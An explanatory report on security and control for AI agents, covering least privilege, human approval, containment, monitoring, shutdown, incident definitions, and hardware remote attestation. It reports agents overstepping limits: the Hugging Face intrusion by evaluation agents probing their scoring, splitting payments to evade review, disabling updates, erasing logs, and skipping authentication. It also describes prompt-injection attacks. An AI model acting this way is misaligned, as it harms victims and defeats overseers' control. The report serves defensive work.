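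An operator must also be able to withdraw authority, which can be difficult once a credential has leaked. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* gives an example from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity-security company. OpenCode, a coding service, told some users that their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed. It said the leak affected 1.4% of users, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder, who might not know about the leak, had to request this. Likewise, if someone stole the benefits office's token, the bank would have to stop accepting it, because deleting it from the office's own server would achieve little.

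### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the access its current task requires, and only while it needs that access. The benefits agent must be able to read claims and order payments to registered accounts. It does not need to change account numbers, open personnel files or delete records, even if the clerk who started it can do all three.

The timing of a permission check can matter as much as what the permission covers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that includes a scheduling component from another company. The organisation grants broad access at start-up and never reviews it. An attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions because the agent relies on saved permissions instead of checking again. The agencies therefore recommend checking each request at a central policy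 decision point and issuing temporary credentials for high-impact actions. In the benefits office, an agent that last checked its permissions at midnight might still pay a suspicious claim that a clerk froze at 2 a.m.

Least privilege also depends on how well the organisation manages its other credentials. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain more access. The principle also cannot prevent misuse of access that the agent needs.

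### The confused deputy in the benefits office

In the confused-deputy problem, someone gets a program to use its permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after a user without access to a billing file got a compiler to overwrite it. AI agents are particularly exposed because they take both their instructions and the material they work on as text.

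Suppose a claimant wants money that the office owes to someone else:

1. The claimant can submit and view his own claim, but he can't order payments or open another person's file.
2. The agent can read every claim and order payments of up to 500 euros.
3. The claimant uploads a rental contract with hidden text. It states that 480 euros due on another claim should go to his account.
4. The model treats this text as part of its task and requests the payment.
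5. The harness sends the request with the agent's valid credential. The gateway sees an amount below 500 euros and lets it through, and the bank pays.

The log shows an ordinary payment by an authorised agent. The Five Eyes agencies describe a similar case in procurement, where legitimate-looking records delay detection.

According to Biometric Update, NIST's answer to this attack combines four measures. The office could apply them as follows:

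- **Delegation:** the agent gets a separate token for each claim, so while it works on this man's claim it has no authority to pay out on another.
- **Least privilege:** the agent can pay only to registered accounts and can't register a new one.
- **Policy separation:** the payment rules are in the gateway, where text in a claimant's document can't change them.
- **Deterministic access decisions:** the gateway compares the claim, amount and account with the office's records using fixed rules, so the same request and records always give the same answer.

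A gap in one measure can make the others ineffective. The gateway in the example applies a fixed rule outside the model, but it checks only the payment amount. The Five Eyes agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. This could catch problems that fixed rules miss, but hidden text might mislead the second agent too, so it should not be able to approve a payment that the fixed rules reject.

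None of this stops a claimant who forges a payslip and collects 480 euros on his own claim, because the task, amount and account are all correct. To catch him, the office has to check the payslip itself, for example with his employer.

### When a person must approve

Human approval means that an action can't take effect until an authorised person accepts it. This is stricter than supervision, where a person watches the agent and can interrupt it, or later review, which may come too late to undo the harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all three at different points, with prior approval for high-impact actions. The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions are high-impact, based on their likely harm and how easy they are to reverse.

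Federal officials disagree about how much human involvement is practical. At a Washington conference on 21 October covered by MeriTalk, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human must "always" be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring as safeguards.

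An advantage of Phogat's position is that a person may notice something the rules did not anticipate and can explain the decision to the people it affects. This matters most for actions that are hard to undo.

However, an agent that asks for approval too often can train its users to click "allow" without thinking, which makes their approval meaningless. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. Lebanon24 reports that, in BeyondTrust's research, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request.

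At a similar rate, a benefits agent that handled 1,000 claims a night would produce around 10,000 requests. At 30 seconds each, clerks would spend 83 hours approving them. If clerks reviewed only the 40 claims that exceeded 500 euros, at ten minutes each, they would need less than seven hours. These figures are invented, but they show why the two officials' positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. Clerks have time to decide carefully if the office sends them only the cases where an error would do the most harm. Those cases should include refusals, and the office should add up payments on the same claim so that the agent can't avoid review by splitting a large sum.

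NIST mentions another way to reduce the number of prompts, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for a series of actions in advance. This would work only if software outside the agent blocked any action not in the plan.

### Network containment

Network containment limits which computers and services an agent can reach. NIST and its partner agencies recommend blocking every destination that isn't on a list of permitted ones (an allowlist) and routing any connection the agent needs through a monitored gateway. Where possible, the agent should run on infrastructure that the operator discards after the task. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels. The agencies are especially concerned about routes through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring.

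These barriers have to withstand an agent that looks for gaps. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also ask operators to give agents clear instructions about a task's limits. Those instructions can't replace containment, as Anthropic's tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet showed.

The benefits office needs a network gateway as well as its policy gateway. The network gateway could stop the agent from sending claimants' files to an unknown website. But the bank has to be on the allowlist, so it would let through every payment order, including the one for 480 euros to the wrong person, because only the policy gateway checks what an order contains.

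### Monitoring that the agent cannot reach

An agent that can alter its own monitoring can remove the evidence of what it did, even without intending to deceive. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person reviews it.

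The October practices extend this separation to the monitoring software. According to the National Law Review, operators should also place canaries where agents might go without permission. A canary can be a fake password or file that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it suggests that an agent has left its permitted area.

A monitor can itself be vulnerable, particularly if it is another AI model that reads the agent's output. The practices advise operators to assume that this output may contain attacks on the monitor, and to test monitors against simulated attacks before relying on them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems so that operators can compare their findings.

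Monitoring can't replace the limits on what an agent may do. If a monitor in the benefits office detects an unusual payment a minute after the bank has made it, the office has still lost the money.

### Shutdown and restart

A shutdown mechanism must stop the agent from causing further effects, which may take more than ending its program. The agent may have orders waiting at the bank, copies running elsewhere or credentials that still work. To stop the benefits agent fully, the office would have to end the harness's loop, cancel pending orders, close the agent's route through the gateway and have the bank revoke its credential.

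Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal told the Washington conference that the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". But participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October practices therefore include automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Otherwise, an agent could keep running unobserved after its monitor crashed.

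Stopping a benefits agent also harms people who are waiting for money. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that systems keep some functions running when others fail. If the fault didn't affect sorting, the office could let the agent keep sorting claims while clerks took over payments.

The October practices ask that, before restarting a system, operators rebuild it from verified copies and test that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanism work. The National Law Review adds that operators can replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, a laboratory's recovery procedure must also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time.

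### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

When something goes wrong, the operator has to decide what kind of incident it is. US law defines a cybersecurity incident mainly by the harm or threat to information and computer systems. The definition covers events that endanger their confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policies. An SI control incident instead starts with actions the agent takes without being instructed to.

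Earlier US work on AI incidents focused on attacks against AI systems. SecurityWeek described a CISA exercise for more than 50 experts on incidents that endangered an AI system, connected systems or the information on them. NIST is now considering whether to split its main incident-response guide into a part on cybersecurity incidents and a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

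The two categories can overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative causes a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for that company. An agent that makes unauthorised payments may cause a control incident without breaking into anything. If the agent's controls stop it in time, the event may be what the agencies call a near-miss, provided that an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

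### Testing the word "uninstructed"

The October definition excludes actions directed by the operator or an attacker, but during an incident it can be hard to establish whether anyone directed an action.

A payment caused by a prompt injection, in which the agent follows hidden text, falls outside the definition of a control incident. The case is less clear if the agent then, without any direction, disables a monitor that would have reported the payment, because that second action could be a control incident by itself. The BeyondTrust expert whose argument Lebanon24 reports objects that investigators often don't know an agent's intent at the time and have only an identity, its permissions and a list of actions. His employer sells identity products, but the objection is sound, because the office needs to block the payments before it knows whether hidden text caused them.

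Suppose a manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it splits a claim for 1,500 euros into three payments to avoid waiting for a clerk. The manager asked for speed but did not tell the agent to bypass the clerk. The definition of a control incident covers "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones, so this would probably count as one if the office considered it significant. The Five Eyes agencies describe a similar problem, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. If the manager had written "use as many payments as you need", the agent would arguably have followed its instructions. The office can avoid much of this ambiguity by recording the task's limits beforehand, as the October practices recommend.

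**The Hugging Face intrusion.** Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

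This case fits the definition of a control incident well. OpenAI had set the agents a cybersecurity task but had not told them to attack an outside company, and the findings do not attribute the attack to an outside adversary. Accounts of the agents' purpose differ, but the attack was uninstructed in either case. Lebanon24, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the agents wanted solutions to problems they couldn't solve. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

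OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. It makes more sense not to count such a reward as direction from the operator. Training influences everything a model does, so a definition that treated rewarded behaviour as instructed would exclude many of the failures it is meant to cover.

The timing of the case also supports BeyondTrust's objection. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, Hugging Face was responding to a break-in without knowing that it was also another company's control incident. Such events appear to be rare in testing. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory, which it doesn't name, disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. But a single incident can be very large, like the one at Hugging Face, which involved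 700 agents.

### Where hardware comes in

The three documents contain little about trusted hardware. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closest, recommending "cryptographic attestation" in which agents prove that they are running expected, unmodified code, but they do not mention a security chip or a TEE. They also recommend isolating agents in "enclaves", but they use the word for separated parts of a system or network, so a supplier could comply without a hardware enclave.

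Neither the National Law Review's summary of the ten October practices nor Biometric Update's account of the identity tenets mentions trusted hardware. The August post that preceded the tenets mentions it once, where NIST notes that many people expect cloud deployments to be more secure because they can use hardware roots of trust.

The recommendation on attestation leaves the operator to choose what measures the agent's software. If the benefits agent's harness calculates its own hash and reports it, an attacker who has altered the harness can make it report the hash of the original. The proof is reliable only if something the attacker can't alter measures the software and signs the result.

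## Remote attestation: what it proves and whom it requires you to trust

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the parties and messages involved in remote attestation, where a chip signs measurements (hashes) of the software it has loaded. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334. The document is informational and doesn't prescribe a chip or a protocol, so a product can fit the architecture and still be insecure.

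One of the document's examples is a bank that might refuse to deal with a computer unless it knows the computer is in a good state. Suppose the benefits office's bank does this and accepts payment orders only while the office's policy gateway is running approved software. The parties then have these roles:

- **Attester:** the office's rented server, which runs the gateway and produces the signed measurements, or evidence
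- **Verifier:** a service at the public audit office that checks the evidence
- **Relying party:** the bank, which acts on the verifier's result
- **Endorser:** the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the key that signs the evidence
- **Reference value provider:** the gateway's vendor, which supplies the hashes of the approved version

### One attestation, step by step

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
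2. **Measurement.** The server collects the hashes of its software, most of which it recorded at start-up.
3. **Signature.** A protected component signs the hashes together with the nonce, using a key that the software under test can't read.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the nonce. It then compares the hashes with the reference values.
5. **Decision.** The bank receives the verifier's result and decides, under its own rules, whether to accept payment orders and for how long.

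The nonce prevents the office from reusing an old report. Without it, an office that altered its gateway in April could keep sending a valid report from March. Timestamps could serve the same purpose, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own.

The verifier might accept the hashes of any version on a list, so that the office can keep working while it installs an update. A positive result therefore shows only that the server is running a version the verifier's policy allows. If the list still includes last year's gateway, which has a known flaw, a server running that version will pass.

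The bank also has to decide what to do when the verifier is down. If it has a recent result, it can keep accepting orders until that result expires. Otherwise it must stop paying claimants or pay them without verification.

### How the register works

A server loads its software in stages. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a protected register. In a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip found in many computers, software cannot set this register directly. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, the chip combines each new hash with the value already there:

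R_new = H(R_old || m)

Here R_old is the current value, m is the hash of the component about to start, || means joining the two end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If the register starts at 0, three components give:

- R₁ = H(0 || m₁), after the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine)
- R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂), after the operating system
- R₃ = H(R₂ || m₃), after the gateway and its rule file

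A toy hash function shows the effect. It joins two three-digit numbers end to end, multiplies the result by 7, adds 5 and takes the remainder after division by 997. For the firmware, 000 and 412 form 000412. Multiplying by 7 and adding 5 gives 2,889, which leaves a remainder of 895. The last two columns show the same calculation with an altered operating system.

| Component | Approved: m | Approved: register | Altered: m | Altered: register |
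|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 895 | 412 | 895 |
| Operating system | 075 | 382 | 076 | 389 |
| Gateway and rule file | 638 | 529 | 638 | 676 |

The gateway's own measurement is 638 in both cases, but the final value changes from 529 to 676 because it depends on everything loaded earlier. The verifier expects 529 and rejects the server. Servers usually send a list of the individual measurements too, so the verifier can repeat the calculation and find the component that changed.

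The altered operating system could lie about what it loads next, but the firmware has already recorded the altered system's hash. Arthur and Challener note in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software cannot remove a measurement because the calculation is one-way. To hide itself, the altered system would have to send a false value for the gateway that brings the register back to 529. In the toy version, anyone can find that value, 617, with a little algebra. Nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

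Nothing measures the first component in the chain, so manufacturers usually put it in read-only memory.

### From security chips to confidential virtual machines

A TPM relies on other components to supply the measurements, and it doesn't encrypt the server's memory. An administrator at the cloud company could change the gateway's memory after start-up, and the register would keep its approved value.

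Confidential virtual machines close much of this gap. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and cloud companies run many on one physical server. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has. The processor also measures what the virtual machine loads at launch and signs the result.

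*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares these products with Intel's older SGX, which protects only selected parts of a program. A confidential virtual machine can run an existing service with few changes, but it also contains a whole operating system, and a flaw in that system could expose the gateway. Arm has a similar design, the Confidential Compute Architecture, for its newer processors.

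AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory outside the main processor's protection. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs offer a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU signs a report with its own key, the verifier checks it alongside the main processor's report, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange. Forough and colleagues caution that protecting one component does not automatically protect the rest of an agent, such as its tools and stored memory.

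### What confidential mode costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) both tested the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200.

| Source | Hardware and task | Cost in throughput |
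|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100, running models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, running a smaller and a larger model | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running models, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running models, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% |

The table gives the loss as a share of normal speed, calculated from Wang and colleagues' data. They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed. They also found that the wait for the first piece of output grew by 21.8% and 27.8%. At a 15% loss of speed, a queue of claims that normally takes the benefits agent six hours would take about seven.

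Much of the slowdown on the B200 seems to depend on the software. In confidential mode, the GPU calculates almost as fast as it does normally, but the main processor takes longer to send it work. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds for each instruction to start a calculation, up from 3.45. In a test with about 181 of these instructions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single batch, the increase fell to 4%.

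Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so their low figures need independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of their slowdown, so it is unclear whether better settings would have reduced it. They advise operators of similar systems to plan for 15–25% extra capacity and then test with their own workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on Nvidia's H200 that the slowdown shrinks as inputs and batches grow. It also tested a system that adds attestation to a confidential virtual machine and found that attestation did not slow the model further.

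The benefits office could avoid most of this cost if it wanted to prove only what its gateway was running. The gateway compares amounts and account numbers using fixed rules, so it doesn't need a GPU.

### From a valid report to "the reviewed code is running now"

A valid report gives the audit office a signature and some hashes. To conclude from these that the server is now running the code someone reviewed, it needs four premises:

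1. The signing key exists only in genuine hardware.
2. The measurement covers everything that affects the gateway's behaviour.
3. The reference value belongs to the code that someone reviewed.
4. Nothing relevant has changed since the measurement.

Each of these depends partly on the cryptography and partly on how the manufacturer, the software vendor and the operator do their work.

#### Is the key only in genuine hardware?

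If the secret key that the manufacturer places in each chip never leaves it, a valid signature must come from that chip. But some manufacturers may generate keys outside the device and copy them in. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the factory must then protect each key all the way into the device.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's certifying key could produce valid reports for any software without owning a chip.

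Generating the key inside the chip removes the copying step, though the manufacturer must still certify the right public key. The verifier can also choose to accept keys only from particular machines. If the audit office registers the benefits office's server, nobody can impersonate that server with a key stolen from another Intel server.

These measures don't protect against a dishonest manufacturer. That risk is small for the benefits office, because Intel would be gambling its reputation to hide a few wrong payments. It is much more serious for two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty, since either might pressure its own chip companies.

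#### Does the measurement cover everything relevant?

Suppose the gateway reads its payment limit from a setting that the office supplies at start-up, outside the measured rule file. The office could then raise the limit from 500 to 5,000 without changing the hashes. According to Gloria Z, such gaps were a major theme when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service. She considers them perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

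Designers can do a lot about this. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential virtual machines, includes its configuration file in the measurement. A small program starts first, enforces those settings, and collects the reports of any attached GPUs. To check a design like this, the auditor has to read the source code and list every input that can change the program's behaviour.

Attestation is harder to apply to data that change every day. The gateway compares each payment with the office's table of registered accounts, which has no fixed reference value because clerks update it constantly. An employee who replaces a claimant's account number can redirect the money while every measurement stays correct. The office has to protect the table by other means, such as requiring two clerks to approve each change.

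#### Does the reference value belong to reviewed code?

Reviewers read source code, but the chip hashes the program compiled from it. An auditor who receives both from the vendor can't tell by looking whether the program was built from that source code. The vendor might have had a clean version reviewed and shipped a different one.

A reproducible build solves this problem. The vendor fixes every tool and library by its hash, so anyone who builds the program from the same source gets an identical file. The audit office can then build the gateway itself and calculate its own reference value. Gloria Z acknowledges that full reproducibility is still unusual. A common substitute is a build service, such as GitHub Actions, that signs a statement about which source it used, but the audit office then has to trust that service.

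RFC 9334 does not specify how to describe reference values or deliver them to the verifier. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a draft that addresses this because the working group's original remit left it out. An operator who buys an attestation product today should therefore ask who supplies the reference values and how they are calculated.

Even if the attested code exactly matches the approved code, the reviewer may have missed a flaw in it. For example, an approved gateway that fails to add up split payments will still pass every attestation.

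#### Has anything changed since?

A server may run for weeks after start-up, and in that time an attacker could exploit a flaw in the operating system and change the gateway in memory. The nonce proves that the signature is fresh, but the hashes it covers may be weeks old. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a computer's state can also change immediately after it produces a report.

Challenging the gateway more often won't reveal an intruder's changes if they affect only the running program, because each reply will contain the same start-up hashes with a new signature. The office can get a new measurement by restarting the gateway from its approved image, for instance every night before the agent begins work. Restarting also removes any change that existed only in memory, though the attacker may use the same flaw again.

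The virtual machine can also leave out remote log-ins, software installers and everything else the gateway doesn't need, so that an intruder has less to use. These precautions make an undetected change less likely. The most accurate conclusion from an attestation report is that the server started with the approved code and nobody is known to have altered it since.

### Which machine, and what else is running?

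All four premises can hold while the client is talking to the wrong computer. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into connections that combine attestation with ordinary internet encryption. The researchers found that an attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then receive the client's data on a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products included Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. An office that sends claimants' files to an attested server therefore needs to know how the product identifies the particular machine.

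A report also covers only one virtual machine. As Gloria Z points out, the same server could run a second one that skips all the checks, and neither would have information about the other. The benefits office's payments are fairly safe from this, because the bank rejects any order without the approved gateway's signature. But the second machine could still read claimants' files if it had access to them.

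A regulator without such a checkpoint has a much harder task. Suppose it wants to confirm that a company uses all of its 10,000 GPUs only for approved work. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of them, at 10^15 operations per second each, would take about 100 days to perform 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the institute where she held her fellowship. The regulator would therefore need to account for every chip, for instance by also measuring electricity use and network traffic.

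### Why regulation is the harder case

Manufacturers designed confidential computing mainly for customers who want to keep data secret from the administrators of a cloud company they don't fully trust. Locked cages and cameras discourage the company's staff from tampering with the machines, and the company could lose business if it attacked its own customers.

In regulation, the party being examined may own the machine. It can choose the firmware, open the case and work on the hardware undisturbed for months, and it may benefit directly from a false report. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract or modify the signing keys. They also note that physical possession makes several attacks possible, so a company may trust devices on its own premises but not devices that others own. All the devices a regulator checks are owned by others.

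The benefits office is in a better position because it rents its server. The cloud company has physical access but little reason to help the office deceive an auditor. If the office moved the gateway to a server in its own basement, the same signed report would be weaker evidence, because the office itself would have physical access. A regulator could partly address this by requiring an independent data centre, or by sealing the server and inspecting it without notice.

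### Hardware failures since 2025

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, exposed signing keys on current Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and both manufacturers replied that such attacks were out of scope. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position, which it had also applied to two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no mitigations and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

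The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs, because those GPUs rely on the processor's confidential virtual machine. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a report with meaningless measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The DDRop attack followed in September 2026 and broke the assurance that a protected machine reads the latest contents of its memory. It required control of the server's software as well as brief physical access. Intel and AMD gave the same reply to it. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that no simple software patch can fix the flaw. Both attacks contradict the vendor's claim, which RAND repeated, that enclaves are tamper-proof.

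The manufacturers respond differently to attacks that need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD's reports without touching the machine. AMD accepted it as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates.

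The manufacturers' position is defensible for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with good physical security. But it leaves a regulator unprotected in the most important case, when the owner of the machine wants to cheat. Attestation can still help the regulator by catching mistakes, outdated software and remote intruders, but the regulator also needs physical safeguards against a determined owner.

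### Revocation and dependence on a few manufacturers

When hardware turns out to be flawed, the verifier has to stop trusting some reports. If a firmware update fixes the flaw, as with Fabricked, the verifier can reject servers that haven't installed it, because signed reports include the firmware version. This works only if someone keeps the verifier's policy current. An audit office that never updates its policy may accept a vulnerable server for years.

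If an attestation key is stolen, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject its signatures. But someone has to discover the theft first. If a server's owner secretly extracts its key, the forged reports carry a valid signature, so verifiers will accept them. Registering individual machines doesn't prevent this, because the stolen key belongs to a registered machine.

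Verifiers also depend on very few companies. Intel and AMD make most server processors, Nvidia leads in GPUs for AI, and all three are American. SC Media reports that researchers and regulatory bodies, including Germany's federal office for information security, question whether confidential computing can give Europe real digital sovereignty. A European public body that relies on attestation reports would have little recourse if a manufacturer ended support for its chips or acted under pressure from the US government.

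One remedy is to publish the designs of security chips so that outsiders can examine them, as OpenTitan and Caliptra do. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. She also acknowledges that manufacturing remains opaque, so an inspector who has read the design still can't easily confirm that a particular chip follows it.

An operator could also divide its trust between manufacturers. The benefits office could run one copy of its gateway on an Intel server and another on an AMD server, and the bank could require signatures from both. A dishonest manufacturer could then not authorise a payment on its own. This would protect much less against an owner with physical access to both servers, because TEE.fail worked on both companies' processors.

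## What attestation can show about an agent

The benefits office's policy gateway applies fixed rules, so a reviewer can read them and work out what it will do with any payment order. If the audit office knows that the approved gateway is running, it knows a good deal about which payments can go through. An AI agent is much harder to assess this way because some of what shapes its behaviour changes while it runs, and nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model and predict its decision on a new claim.

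Prompt injection adds to the difficulty because it changes what an agent does without changing its software. Forough and colleagues cite the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, leak sensitive data without any action by the user. The attack didn't need to alter Copilot's software, so hashes of that software would have looked normal.

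### Which parts of an agent can be hashed

The harness usually begins by giving the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as the agent's role and the rules for paying claims. The office could hash this prompt before the agent starts work, but it could not hash everything else that affects a decision beforehand.

| Part of the agent | Can the office hash it in advance? | What can still change |
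|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the office has the file | A provider may update a model that the office reaches over the internet |
| System prompt | Yes | The harness may add details during the run |
| Tools on the office's server | Yes | The agent may load new tools while it runs |
| Tools that other organisations run | Only the office's own connecting code | The other organisation's code and its answers |
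| Memory | Only its state at the start | Each claim can add to it |
| Claims and other outside text | No | New documents arrive every night |

If the office uses a commercial model over the internet, only the provider can measure the weights. Developers often publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, *AI Identity*, 2026).

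*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) suggests fixing the agent's full set of tools at start-up and including it in the measurement. A verifier could then confirm that the agent had those tools and no others during the session. The paper calls the idea speculative and points out that tools that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The benefits agent might reasonably have one tool for reading claim files and another for emailing claimants, but with both it could send someone's file to a stranger.

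The harness can hash each document when it arrives, which gives the office a record of what the agent read. But a verifier can't check a new claim against an approved hash, because none exists.

Models also often pick among likely words at random, so the same claim may get different decisions on different nights. Turning off the randomness would make the agent's decisions repeatable, but the office would still have to run the agent to find out what it does with a new claim. Kurtz and Krawiecka therefore go too far when they argue that attestation gives complete assurance about behaviour when a program is fixed and always gives the same result for the same input. The gateway is easier to trust mainly because a reviewer can understand its rules.

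### Four meanings of "attesting an agent"

A supplier who offers to attest an agent could mean any of four things:

- **Identity:** this request comes from the benefits agent's process and not from some other program.
- **Configuration:** the agent is using the approved model, system prompt and tools.
- **Execution of a safeguard:** a particular check ran before the agent replied or acted.
- **Conduct:** the agent's actions stayed within the limits of its task.

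Methods for verifying identity are the most mature. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, gives each running process a short-lived certificate. A companion program, SPIRE, issues the certificate after checking properties of the process, such as its user account and the hash of the software package it came from. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses SPIFFE and related standards in production.

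A certificate of this kind shows the bank which process is making a request, but not which model the process uses or what it will do next. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) raises the same problem with signed records of an agent's actions. If someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the agent's software can still sign valid records with the same key.

The software that checks identity also has to run outside the model. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two agents had instructions to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed to skip the check in one direction, apparently because the models treated the policy as negotiable.

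### Checking the configuration: Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. The system also checks identities and certificates, applies rules to each tool call and keeps a log.

The researchers simulated eight organisations, each with five agents handling student records, and used two of the organisations for the attack tests. They tried 14 kinds of attack, each in five wordings on five models, and ran every combination three times, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five AI models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

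With all the blocking checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. For some attacks, Nguyen and Husain inferred part of the results from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks they measured at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request.

The configuration check had these effects:

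| Attack | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hidden instructions in a document (prompt injection) | 52% | 52% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because each of those attacks changed exactly the item that the check compares, and a working comparison should catch that every time. The 0% score for a swapped model is more informative. The replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap.

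Prompt injection stayed at an average of 52% because hidden text in a document does not change the model, tools or system prompt. Models varied widely, with one resisting in 93% of trials and two never resisting.

ATI's main weakness as evidence is that its checks ran in the same process as the simulated agents, with no hardware to sign the results. A dishonest host could therefore report false hashes. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that uses signed reports, but the host of the agent being checked produces them, and the attack results don't come from the package. The simulation checked only the first agent that each request reached. Four of the five judging models were also being tested.

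### Several agents in one TEE

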